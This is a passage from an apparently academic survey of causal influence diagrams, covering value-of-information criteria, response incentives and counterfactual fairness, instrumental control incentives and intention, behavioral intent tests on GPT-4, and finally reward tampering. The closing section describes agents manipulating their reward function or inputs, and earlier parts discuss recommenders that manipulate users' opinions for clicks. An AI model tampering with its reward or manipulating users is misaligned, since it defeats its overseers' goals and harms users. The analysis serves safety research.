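Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, extended the graphical test to soluble influence diagrams. The test removes nonrequisite information links one at a time and rechecks the rest after each removal, because removing one link can make another nonrequisite. The order of removal does not affect the final graph. A chance node $X$ can have value for a decision $D$ if and only if the link $X \to D$ remains in that graph. Nilsson and Lauritzen had already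 shown that the removed links have no value. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved that each remaining link from a chance node has value in at least one model.

Their proof has to deal with later decisions that make an earlier observation unnecessary. Suppose that $X$ is a coin flip, and that the agent scores a point if its final decision $D'$ matches $X$. The agent observes $X$ at an earlier decision $D$, and its choice there can pass the value of $X$ on to $D'$. But if the agent observes $X$ at $D'$ too, it doesn't need to observe $X$ at $D$.

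The remedy is a second task that makes the final decision depend on the first. Nature draws two hidden bits, and $D$ determines which of them $D'$ sees. $D'$ must then name one of the two positions and state the bit there. The agent scores one point if the bit is correct and another if the position matches $X$. If $D$ sees $X$, it can reveal the bit in the matching position, and the agent scores 2 every time. If $D$ doesn't see $X$, it reveals the bit in the other position half the time. $D'$ can then do no better than name the matching position and guess its bit, so the average score falls to 1.75. For longer sequences of decisions, van Merwijk and colleagues arrange tasks like this in a tree, with a task for each later decision that the information must pass through.

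The criterion has been applied to a system that receives a suggested action from a human at each step. The suggestion meets the criterion, which formalises an earlier claim that such a system can learn about its reward from the orders it receives. The open-source library PyCID implements the criterion.

The theorem does not cover an agent's memory of its own past decisions. In the diagram with arrows $D \to D' \to U$ and $D \to U$, the link $D \to D'$ passes the test but has no value in any model. The agent can choose the best pair of decisions in advance, so it gains nothing from observing $D$ before choosing $D'$.

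A past decision can be worth remembering when it stores something the agent would otherwise forget. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, give a small example. A first decision sees a coin flip, and a second decision sees only the first. The agent scores 1 if the second decision matches the coin. By copying the coin, the first decision serves as a note to the second, and the agent always scores 1. Without the link between the two decisions, its average is 0.5. The diagram is insoluble, because the right way to read the note depends on the rule used to write it. (Similar signalling can take place between separate agents.)

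Lee and Bareinboim's 2020 paper includes a test that can prove some observations and remembered decisions worthless even in insoluble diagrams. Nobody knows whether the test is complete. It requires several separation conditions, and Carey and colleagues showed that one of them is indispensable in the following sense. If every decision in a graph can affect utility, every observation passes the single-decision test, and that separation condition fails for every observation, then each observation has value in some model. This result covers the two-decision coin example.

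They could not do the same for the remaining conditions, because an agent can pass information through its other decisions. In one of their models, an observation raises the best achievable utility from 10.95 to 10.99, so it is worth 0.04. If two more decisions are added to the graph, they can encode the missing bit while still serving their own purposes. The agent then reaches the maximum of 11 without the observation, which no longer adds anything. Some other model with the larger graph might still give the observation value, or there may be no such model, in which case Lee and Bareinboim's test is incomplete.

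No complete criterion for insoluble diagrams seems to have appeared since. In their 2026 introduction, Bareinboim and colleagues take up a broader problem, in which the agent chooses which variables to act on as well as which to observe. They point out that controlling every available variable can be worse than leaving some to their natural causes.

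## Response incentives and fairness

Race has no value of information for a grade predictor that sees each applicant's high school. Yet if an applicant had been of another race, they might have gone to a different school and received a different prediction. Value of information does not capture this dependence, so describing which changes in the world would alter an agent's decision requires a second concept.

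### Which changes alter the decision

In the terms of Everitt and colleagues, a policy *responds* to a variable $X$ if some intervention on $X$ would change the decision in at least one setting of the background factors:

$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$$

A variable $X$ has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it, whether or not the agent observes $X$ itself. Some response incentives are desirable. For example, designers want a system to respond to its shutdown button.

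A response incentive on $X$ requires that changes in $X$ affect one of the agent's observations and that the agent has a use for that observation. The minimal reduction of a diagram leaves out the information links from all nonrequisite observations. A diagram with one decision admits a response incentive on $X$ if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from $X$ to the decision. In the grade predictor, the reduction removes the link from gender but keeps the link from high school. The diagram therefore admits a response incentive on race, which has a directed path to the decision through high school, but not on gender.

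The soundness proof relies on the fact that some optimal policy uses only requisite observations. If the minimal reduction has no directed path from $X$ to the decision, changing $X$ cannot alter anything this policy uses, so its decision stays the same in every setting. One such policy is enough to rule out a response incentive, although other optimal policies may still respond to $X$. For example, a predictor with two equally good answers could choose between them based on gender without losing accuracy.

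To prove completeness, Everitt and colleagues adapt their construction for value of information so that $X$ works like a switch. In the simplest case, the agent must match a hidden sign $S$, which is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, and it observes $W = X \cdot S$. $X$ is always 1, so $W$ reveals $S$. Forcing $X$ to 0 removes that information, so the agent can no longer match $S$ every time. Under any optimal policy, the intervention therefore changes the decision for at least one value of $S$. Observing $X$ has no value in this model because $X$ never varies.

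In the grade predictor, hiding the school reverses the result for race:

| Variable | Model sees the school | School hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Response incentive only | Value of information only |
| High school | Both | Value of information only |
| Gender | Neither | Neither |

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, propose that a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Formally, a policy $\pi$ is counterfactually fair with respect to a sensitive attribute $A$ if

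$$P_\pi(D_{a'} = d \mid \mathrm{pa}_D, a) = P_\pi(D = d \mid \mathrm{pa}_D, a)$$

for every decision $d$, every alternative value $a'$, and every combination of observations $\mathrm{pa}_D$ and attribute $a$ that can occur. The left-hand side is the counterfactual probability of the same decision if the attribute had been $a'$.

The first example is an insurer that predicts accidents from the color of a car. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Pricing by color alone charges this group more, even though it doesn't use race. If the relationships are linear, adding race to the regression removes the part of the color preference due to race, and the resulting prices are counterfactually fair.

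Everitt and colleagues proved that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to $A$ exactly when $A$ has a response incentive. If $A$ has no response incentive, some optimal policy never changes its decision when $A$ changes, so its probabilities don't change either. The proof of the other direction must account for policies that randomise, which can keep the probabilities equal while changing the outcome for particular people. Suppose such a policy is both fair and optimal. Because it is fair, changing $A$ leaves the same set of decisions possible, and because it is optimal, all of those decisions are equally good. A new policy that always takes the first decision in the set, in some fixed order, is therefore still optimal and never responds to $A$.

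The theorem makes it possible to assess a training procedure before training a model. In their 2023 tutorial, Carey and colleagues contrast this with auditing a finished model by calculating how fair its predictions are.

Kusner and colleagues proved that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it depends only on variables that are not descendants of the sensitive attribute. Unfairness therefore requires a directed path from the attribute to the decision in the original diagram. This older test shows only whether unfairness is possible, and it is possible for both race and gender in the grade predictor because both have such a path. The response incentive criterion rules out an incentive for unfairness with respect to gender, because a predictor can be accurate without using it.

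### The price of hiding the school

Everitt and colleagues suggest removing high school from the predictor's inputs. No path then leads from race to the prediction, so no policy can be counterfactually unfair with respect to race. But gender is then the model's only input, and in the numerical example its accuracy falls from 0.75 to 0.55.

Letting the model see both race and school would not reduce this loss of accuracy. Suppose a ten-sided die decides each applicant's school. Applicants in the first group attend a good school on a roll of 7 or less, and those in the second group on a roll of 3 or less. Anyone in the first group at a weak school would also have attended a weak school had they been in the second group, so fairness requires the same prediction for weak schools in both groups. Anyone in the second group at a good school would also have attended a good school had they been in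 the first, so the prediction for good schools must be the same in both groups too. But a first-group applicant at a good school would have had a 4 in 7 chance of attending a weak school in the second group. Good and weak schools must therefore get the same prediction, which limits accuracy to 0.55. The limit is the same for every other way of assigning schools that fits the probabilities.

Once the school is hidden, race has value of information, so the response incentive can return if the university later adds an input that race affects, such as a postcode. Everitt and colleagues recommend checking value of information to catch such problems early.

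Making a predictor fair reduces its accuracy less when the inputs contain information about applicants that race does not affect. Kusner and colleagues tested this on survey data from 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and admission test scores. They assumed that race and sex affect all of these scores. One fair predictor used an estimate of each student's underlying knowledge, and another used the part of each score that race and sex did not predict.

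| Predictor | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| All inputs, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Race and sex left out | 0.894 |
| Unexplained part of each score | 0.918 |
| Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair predictors' errors are only 5–6% larger than those of the unrestricted model, although their fairness depends on the assumed causal model being right. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) points to evidence that fairness and accuracy can rise together when the test labels are fair. This is more helpful when the labels are biased reviewers' scores than when a university wants to predict the grades its students will get.

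### Unfair predictions from fair labels

Counterfactual fairness concerns a model's predictions and ignores how unequal the training labels already were. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, compare the two. They measure the disparity in a variable by the gap between its averages in two groups, and define the introduced disparity as the amount by which the gap in the predictions $\hat{Y}$ exceeds the gap in the labels $Y$:

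$$\text{introduced disparity} = |\mathrm{gap}(\hat{Y})| - |\mathrm{gap}(Y)|$$

In the grade example, 65% of the first group and 45% of the second get high grades, a gap of 0.20. The most accurate predictor that sees the school predicts high grades for 70% and 30%, a gap of 0.40, so it introduces a disparity of 0.20. If the model instead outputs a probability and is trained to minimise squared error, the best outputs are 0.8 for good schools and 0.3 for weak ones. These average 0.65 and 0.45 in the two groups, so the model introduces no disparity.

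Small differences can grow much more than this. In an example from Ashurst and colleagues, 51% of mathematics graduates and 49% of statistics graduates pass a hiring test. Among male applicants, 80% studied mathematics, and among female applicants, 80% studied statistics. The pass rates of men and women differ by only 0.012. A model that must predict either pass or fail predicts that every mathematics graduate will pass and every statistics graduate will fail, so the gap between men's and women's predicted pass rates is 0.6.

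Some model with a given graph gives every optimal predictor an introduced disparity if and only if at least one requisite observation is d-connected to the sensitive attribute. A correlation is enough for this, whereas a response incentive requires a directed path. The conditions are stricter for squared error and other losses that make the expected label the best prediction, because training can then favor an introduced disparity only if the predictor does not observe the attribute and the attribute would have value of information.

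Both conditions hold in another of their examples, where a model predicts the result of a final music test from an initial test. Half of the men and half of the women have high aptitude. In the final test, 95% of people with high aptitude and 5% of the others pass, whatever their gender, so the labels are fair. But the initial test is biased. Every man with high aptitude passes it, but only 90% of women with high aptitude do. Among people with low aptitude, 5% pass. A model trained with squared error predicts a pass in the final test with probability 0.905 for those who passed the initial test and about 0.10 for those who failed. These predictions average 0.52 for men and 0.48 for women.

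Giving the model each person's gender removes the gap, because the model can then correct for the biased test. Ashurst and colleagues proved that this always works with such losses for optimal predictors whose outputs are not later rounded to accept or reject. However, equal averages do not make the predictor fair to each individual. Women who fail the initial test now get 0.14, while women who pass get 0.903, slightly less than before. The predictor also remains counterfactually unfair, because gender affects the initial test result, which the model needs.

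### Doubts about the graph

All these results assume that the causal graph is known. Race and gender raise a special difficulty because people disagree about whether they can be separate nodes with their own arrows.

According to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025), critics such as Issa Kohler-Hausmann and Lily Hu argue that standard causal models cannot represent race as a cause. An intervention is supposed to change one variable without changing the mechanisms behind the others. If race is socially constructed, it partly consists of facts about names, education and neighborhoods, so nobody can change race while holding all of those fixed. On this view, an arrow from race to high school wrongly treats the two as separate.

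Kusner and colleagues had already defended calling race a cause by treating an intervention on it as shorthand for many more specific changes. Experimenters can make some of these changes, such as changing the name on a résumé. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan randomly assigned names to résumés and found that those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

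Mossé and colleagues propose using a detailed model containing names, schools and other attributes alongside a simpler one in which race summarises them. Changing race in the simpler model means changing some of these attributes in the detailed one. The modeller must state which ones, and different choices lead to different verdicts on discrimination. This answers the claim that causal models cannot represent race, but the graph still depends partly on a moral judgement. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) takes the social construction of race as a reason to prefer Kusner and colleagues' approach. If race has shaped an applicant's other features, a fair comparison should change those features along with race.

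Other recent work tries to rely on less knowledge of the graph. Valério et al. (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, resample the data to find the graphs compatible with expert knowledge, and report how much the fairness measures vary among them. Their method assumes no hidden variables. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) infers only the arrows between clusters of variables, and assumes that these arrows form no cycles. It aims for interventional fairness, which does not involve counterfactuals. Kusner and colleagues had warned that constraints on average effects can hide discrimination against half of a population if the other half benefits equally.

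Some conclusions depend on very little of the graph. Once the school is hidden, gender is the only remaining input, so ruling out a response incentive on race requires only that race does not affect gender. Ruling out a response incentive on gender in the original design requires much more, including that gender has no effect on education or grades.

### Doubts about the standard

Critics have called counterfactual fairness both too strict and too lenient. In 2017, Niki Kilbertus and colleagues objected that it rules out effects that pass through a legitimate factor. In 2020, Carey and colleagues considered a model that predicts car accidents from an applicant's address, which depends on race. Some people would accept address as a reasonable input. Path-specific fairness allows for this by ruling out only effects along paths that someone has judged unfair.

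Judging whether a path is fair is difficult because a legitimate factor can carry bias from elsewhere. In an example from Ashurst and colleagues, reviewers value degrees in mathematics and statistics equally, at 5 points, but add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men make up 80% of the mathematicians and 20% of the statisticians. A model given only the degree therefore predicts 5.6 for mathematicians and 4.4 for statisticians, so the path from gender through degree carries the reviewers' bias.

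Carey and colleagues also suggest an alternative that doesn't require judging paths. Under their combined test, there is an incentive for unfairness only if the sensitive attribute has both a response incentive and value of information. The accident predictor passes because race adds no information once the address is known. But in their example the address affects how many accidents are recorded, not how many happen, so a model can pass the test while charging some neighborhoods on the basis of biased records.

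The charge of leniency comes from *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters, 2023). In its example, an employer hires people to maximise the number of satisfied customers, which depends on how well and how many hours the employees work. Future parental leave reduces those hours but does not affect the job application, so every policy based on the application is counterfactually fair with respect to leave, even one that guesses from age and gender who will take leave and rejects them. Here, leave has value of information but no response incentive, just as race does when the school is hidden.

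Jørgensen and colleagues propose changing the objective that the employer maximises. Someone first chooses the essential features, which are legitimate grounds for a decision even if they correlate with the protected attribute. The objective is fair if the protected attribute has no value of information for a decision-maker who knows these features. In this example, the essential feature is quality of work, and measuring each person's hours against the average for people with the same leave status makes the objective fair.

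For the grade predictor, whether rewarding accuracy is fair depends on which features are considered essential. If the quality of an applicant's education is essential, race adds no value beyond it, and rewarding accuracy is fair even when the model sees the school. If no feature is essential, race adds a value of 0.05 and rewarding accuracy is unfair. Judging by their own intuitions, Jørgensen and colleagues know of no fair policy that their standard forbids.

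Two other objections go beyond the choice of causal effects. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) rejects a policy if every decision-maker would prefer the same feasible alternative, even if they put different weights on diversity. When their preferences are otherwise similar, the policies that pass this test use a separate threshold for each group. Such policies usually respond to group membership, so a university that wants a diverse intake may have good reason to violate counterfactual fairness. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) argues for also measuring the influence of people's surroundings, which no individual's features capture. For the grade predictor, that would mean asking why some schools are weak.

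### How large the effects are

A graph shows that a response incentive is possible, but not how many people it affects. In the grade example, with the single die, a change of race would alter the prediction for the 40% of applicants who roll 4 to 7. If each applicant instead has an independent die for each race, the figure is 58%. Other functions that fit the same data give anything from 40% to 100%.

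An effect that the graph allows can still be negligible. Kusner and colleagues drew arrows from sex to the law students' earlier grades and test scores, but the estimated effects were so weak that even the predictor without any fairness constraint was close to fair with respect to sex. To see how often introduced disparities arise, Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random six-variable models that met each of their graphical criteria. The disparity exceeded 0.01 in 20% of the models when training rewarded only correct answers, and in 16% when it used a loss that makes the expected label the best prediction. Random models may not resemble real admissions or hiring, where measuring the effects takes data. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) shows how to divide the accuracy lost to fairness constraints among the causal paths, so that a designer can see how much accuracy would be lost by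 removing each effect.

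## Value of control, instrumental control incentives and intention

Response incentives concern what affects an agent's decision. For the recommender, the question is instead what the decision affects and whether the agent gains from that effect. A system that changes users' opinions by accident may need a different remedy from one that gets clicks by changing them.

### What an agent would value controlling

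The value of control of a variable is how much an agent's best achievable utility would rise if the agent could also choose how that variable depends on its causes. Shachter introduced the idea in 1986. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, illustrates it with the coin-guessing game, in which a player who can't see the coin averages 0.5. A player who controls the coin can always place it heads up, say heads and score 1, so control is worth 0.5. In symbols,

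$$\mathrm{VoC}(X) = \max_{\pi,\, g^X} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{g^X}] - \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]$$

where $U$ is the agent's total utility and $g^X$ is a soft intervention on $X$.

In the numerical recommender, the best policy shows polarising posts and gets 0.78 clicks per user. If the recommender could also set each user's opinion directly, it would agitate everyone and get 0.90. The value of control over opinion is therefore 0.12 clicks per user.

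Control can also be valuable because it improves the agent's information. In the holiday example, control over the weather is worth 3, because permanent sunshine raises expected utility from 7 to 10. Control over the forecast is worth 1, because the holidaymaker could make the forecast always correct, which raises expected utility from 7 to 8 without affecting the weather.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with one decision admits positive value of control for $X$ if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from $X$ to a utility node. Shachter's earlier test uses the full diagram instead, so it rules out fewer variables. In the grade predictor, for example, the full diagram contains the path gender → predicted grade → accuracy, but the minimal reduction leaves out the first arrow, so controlling gender has no value.

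The soundness proof resembles the one for response incentives. For any new function for $X$, some optimal policy uses only requisite observations. If the minimal reduction has no directed path from $X$ to utility, $X$ can't affect utility under that policy, so the agent could have done equally well with the original function. To prove completeness, Everitt and colleagues construct, for each graph that has such a path, a model in which changing $X$ either raises utility directly or gives the agent better information.

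Value of control overstates what an agent will try to do, because it ignores whether the agent can influence the variable. In the grade example, control over race would be worth 0.02 to a predictor that sees the school, control over the school 0.05, control over education 0.15 and control over the grade 0.25, since a predictor that could give everyone a high grade would always be right. But its predictions affect none of these variables. Carey and colleagues make the same point with a chess program, for which the opponent's immediate resignation would always be valuable, even if no move could bring it about. In the fuller diagram of the recommender, every node except the decision admits value of control, including users' opinions before they saw any posts.

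Value of control is still useful for anticipating changes to a design. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe it as showing what an agent would like to influence if it could. A designer who plans to give a system new powers can use it to find out which ones the system would have reason to use.

### What an agent gains from the influence it has

An instrumental control incentive requires both that the agent can influence a variable and that this influence matters for its utility. Everitt and colleagues define it with a nested counterfactual. Given observations $\mathrm{pa}_D$, there is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some alternative decision $d$ gives

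$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}_D]$$

On the left, the agent still acts as its policy prescribes, but $X$ takes the value it would have had under $d$. Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest picturing two copies of the decision, one that affects the world only through $X$ and one that affects it in every other way. The incentive exists if changing the first copy alone would change utility.

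Switching only the first copy to the apolitical post keeps users calm and lowers expected clicks from 0.78 to 0.30, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinion.

Judea Pearl calls this kind of difference a natural indirect effect, the effect of a decision that travels through a chosen intermediate variable. Here it is $0.30 - 0.78 = -0.48$. The direct effect of switching to the apolitical post, with opinion left as the polarising post would leave it, is $0.58 - 0.78 = -0.20$. The two don't add up to the total effect of switching, which is $0.50 - 0.78 = -0.28$, because agitation adds far more clicks to polarising posts than to apolitical ones. So there is no single correct figure for how many clicks the recommender gets by changing opinions.

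In a particular model, an instrumental control incentive can exist even when further control has no value. Suppose polarising posts agitated every user instead of 80% of them. The recommender would then get 0.90 clicks without further control over opinion, so that control would have no value. The instrumental control incentive would remain, because clicks would still fall to 0.30 if the posts stopped affecting opinion.

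A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from the decision, through $X$, to a utility node. If no directed path leads from the decision to $X$, a different decision leaves $X$ unchanged, and if none leads from $X$ to a utility node, changing $X$ leaves utility unchanged. In both cases the two sides of the definition are equal, so there is no incentive.

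In Carey's completeness proof, the decision has two options, 0 and 1, and each variable along the path copies the choice, so the utility equals it. The only optimal decision is 1, and forcing $X$ to the value it would have had under 0 lowers utility from 1 to 0. The test doesn't require the minimal reduction, because a path that starts at the only decision can't return to it through an information link.

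The fuller diagram of the recommender admits instrumental control incentives only on clicks and influenced opinions, and the grade predictor's diagram admits one only on accuracy. If predictions affected students' later performance, the second diagram would also admit an incentive to influence grades, because the predictor could improve its accuracy by making its predictions come true.

### The four concepts in a one-step decision process

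The four incentive concepts give different answers for the states $S_1$ and $S_2$ and the reward $R_2$ of the one-step Markov decision process. Everitt and colleagues work through this case in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*:

| Concept | What the graph must contain | $S_1$ | $S_2$ | $R_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | An open path to downstream utility, given the decision and other observations | Yes | No | No |
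| Response incentive | A directed path to the decision in the minimal reduction | Yes | No | No |
| Value of control | A directed path to utility in the minimal reduction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instrumental control incentive | A directed path from the decision to utility through the variable | No | Yes | Yes |

The agent would benefit from a better starting state but can't affect it. It can affect the next state and the reward, but these come after its action, so it can't observe them before choosing how to act.

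As with the earlier tests, a "no" is conclusive, but a "yes" shows only that the incentive is possible. According to Carey, nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the graph allows it. A proof of how often this happens might resemble the argument that d-connected variables are almost always dependent, but it would not show how strong the incentive is.

When an agent makes several decisions, an incentive at one of them can depend on how the agent makes the others. In Carey's example, a lock opens on the digits 9, 9. If the agent enters 9 first, it has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit, but if it enters 8 first, the second digit makes no difference. An incentive could therefore hold for every policy at the other decisions, only for the optimal ones, or for just some. The single-decision test can still rule out all three versions. If the required path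 is missing when every other decision is treated as a chance node, no policy at those decisions can create the incentive.

### Influence without an incentive

An agent can also change a variable as a side effect. Suppose a recommender's most interesting posts make users gloomy, but gloom has no effect on clicks. Every optimal policy may then make users gloomier, even though there is no instrumental control incentive on their mood.

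In 2021, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman argued that this gap undermines a proposed remedy for manipulation. The remedy rewards the recommender for the clicks a model predicts users would have made with their original opinions. This removes the instrumental control incentive on users' influenced opinions, because those opinions no longer have a path to utility.

Armstrong and Gorman's example is a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players in order to sell weapons. A player who loses to someone with a flashy, expensive mace may come to overrate maces and buy one. To discourage this, the designers have the system predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed. But the match also teaches the player how to fight with a mace, and the designers leave that effect in place.

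Rankings and skills always change together in the game's data, so a predictive model that attributes mace purchases to the changed ranking fits as well as one that attributes them to the new skill. If the system has learned the second model, restoring the original ranking doesn't change its predictions. It continues to choose opponents with maces, and players continue to overrate them. The ranking has no path to the system's utility, but it shares information with the skill, which does have one.

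The problem disappears if the expensive weapon is a sword that works like the cheap one. Players then learn the same skill from either opponent, so skill can't be a proxy for the ranking. Applying the remedy to skill as well would help with the mace, but a real game has many such variables, and each correction removes more of what the system was meant to optimise.

Everitt and colleagues accepted that an agent may still influence a variable it has no incentive to control, and *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* lists this among the limitations that still needed analysis. They had originally called the concept a "control incentive", and added "instrumental" to distinguish control as a means to utility from control as a side effect or through shared information. The new name makes the claim more accurate, but it doesn't help a designer who wants to prevent influence on players' rankings.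 Removing the incentive protects a variable only if the variable is also stable against side effects.

Carey later defined a broader concept, the impact incentive, to include side effects. It compares optimal policies with a baseline policy, such as showing only inert posts. There is an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves it more than a chosen distance from its baseline value in at least one setting of the background factors. A graph admits an impact incentive whenever the decision has directed paths to both the variable and some utility node, even if the paths are separate. The players' ranking meets this condition, but so do many harmless variables, which makes the test much less selective.

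Whether an effect counts as a side effect can also depend on how someone draws the diagram. Carey considers an agent that uses Q-learning, a method that estimates the expected reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The next state has an instrumental control incentive if the diagram treats the whole system as the agent and reward as its utility, but it is a side effect if the diagram treats only the final choosing step as the agent and the estimate as its utility. The machine and its effects on the world are the same in both diagrams, so redrawing the agent's boundary doesn't make a harmful effect any less finely tuned to reward.

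### From incentives to intentions

Instrumental control incentives also include some effects that the agent would rather avoid, because the definition requires only that utility would be *different*. Definitions of intention require that the effect was a reason for the choice. *Inference of intention and permissibility in moral decision making* (2015), by Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, infers intentions by comparing influence diagrams with counterfactual versions of them, and uses this model to explain people's judgements about trolley problems. Everitt and colleagues consider this account more refined than their own concept of instrumental control incentives, but not fully formal.

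*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention using structural causal models. Roughly, someone who takes an action intends an outcome if they would not have taken the action had it made no difference to that outcome.

In the standard trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever, which diverts it to a side track where it will kill one man. Let the agent's utility be minus the number of deaths. Pulling the lever gives −1 and leaving it gives −5, so the agent pulls it. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on the man's death, because utility would be 0 if it could pull the lever without killing him. But the agent does not intend the death, because even if the man were certain to die anyway, leaving the lever would give −6 and the agent would still pull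 it.

In a variant called the loop, the side track rejoins the main one, and the trolley stops only if it hits the man. If the trolley were certain to hit him whatever the agent did, leaving the lever alone would also give −1, and the agent would have no reason to pull it. This agent therefore does intend to hit the man. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that people typically judge pulling the lever less permissible in the loop.

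Carey calls their test *additive* intent, because it adds an effect to the rejected option, and proposes a *subtractive* test that removes the effect from the chosen option. Both tests look for the smallest set of variables that would close the gap between the two options. They agree about the trolley problems but disagree about whether the numerical recommender intends to influence opinion:

| Test | Question | Expected clicks | Intent to influence opinion? |
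|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Would the apolitical post be as good if users' opinions were as the polarising post leaves them? | 0.58, against 0.78 | No |
| Subtractive | Would the polarising post lose its advantage if users' opinions were as the apolitical post leaves them? | 0.30, against 0.50 | Yes |

The additive test fails because agitation alone doesn't make apolitical posts popular enough, but the subtractive test succeeds because polarising posts do worse than apolitical ones when users stay calm. If a regulator asked whether this recommender was manipulating people on purpose, the answer would therefore depend on the definition. The subtractive result seems more natural here, since the recommender would not choose polarising posts if they left users calm.

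Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refined the additive approach to cover particular outcomes in particular circumstances. Suppose an agent follows policy $\pi$ and could have followed $\hat\pi$ instead. Their central condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{Y_{\pi \mid W}}\big]$$

Here $Y$ is a set of variables, and $W$ lists the settings of the background factors in which each variable in $Y$ takes the value it would have had under $\pi$. The condition holds if guaranteeing those outcomes would make the alternative at least as good as $\pi$. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes if the condition holds and no smaller choice of variables or settings would satisfy it.

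Allowing several variables lets the definition cover people who act for more than one reason. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction, and no single benefit would be enough to make her donate. She intends all three, but not the newsletter subscription that comes with the donation.

Restricting the settings prevents lucky outcomes from counting as intended. Suppose a recommender earns utility from watch time, and users sometimes fall asleep with the app running. The recommender can't cause users to fall asleep, so it doesn't intend the resulting watch time. Ward and colleagues found that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending a specific outcome can give the opposite result. If a sleeping user produces the highest utility, the recommender intends the sleep under that definition, but not the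 watching it does cause.

Despite these differences, the graphical test for intention is the same as for an instrumental control incentive. The outcome must lie on a directed path from the decision to utility. For intention, however, the diagram represents the agent's beliefs. In an example from philosophy, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Hitting the pedestrian achieves Louis's goal in the real world but not in the model that represents his beliefs, so he did not intend it.

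### Testing for intentions from behavior

A trained system's beliefs are hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues also proposed a behavioral test. An evaluator makes an outcome certain in advance, lets the system adapt, and checks whether its policy changes. If it does, the outcome was part of the reason for the original policy. The test agrees with the definition based on beliefs if the system acts optimally under every such change to its environment and switches policies only for a strictly higher utility.

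They first applied the test to agents trained by other researchers on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behavior. An agent trained with the coin in many different places changed course, which is evidence that it intended to get the coin. A full test would check every minimal set of outcomes, which is infeasible.

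Ward and colleagues also gave an early demonstration on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. They instructed it to make a user say "banana", and it answered a question about breakfast with hints about a long yellow fruit. The hints stopped when the user mentioned a banana first, but continued when the user mentioned an apple instead. By the behavioral test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple". In another version, the researchers told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 then tried to elicit "monkey" first and moved on once the user had said it, as an agent with an instrumental goal would.

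These were a handful of conversations, and deciding whether a reply had changed in a meaningful way took judgement. The test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because its behavior changed once that outcome was certain.

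Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the French text as instructions for C-4 until the user named the explosive, in which case the example resembles that of Louis and the pedestrian. Or it may have recognised the text from the start, and the explicit mention shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. On the second explanation, the original translation may have been intentional. We can't tell from the replies alone which explanation is right, because the added sentence changed the information in the prompt as well as making the outcome certain.

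## Reward tampering and designs that remove the incentive

Reward tampering occurs when an agent influences the process that computes its reward instead of doing the intended task. An agent trained by reinforcement learning maximises whatever reward it observes, so it may have an instrumental control incentive on that process. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) use causal influence diagrams in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* to locate this incentive and work out which designs remove it.

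### Tampering and gaming

In a reward process, sensors or other sources supply information about the environment, and a reward function, usually a program, turns that information into a number. People may also update the function over time, for example by rating the agent's behavior.

In *reward function tampering*, an agent changes its reward function or interferes with updates to it. Some versions of a Super Mario game have a bug that lets players run their own code through a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its score directly. An agent that learns from users' ratings could instead influence the users. In *input tampering*, the agent gives the function false information without changing it. In a hypothetical example from Everitt and colleagues, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have reached its destination,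 so it stops driving.

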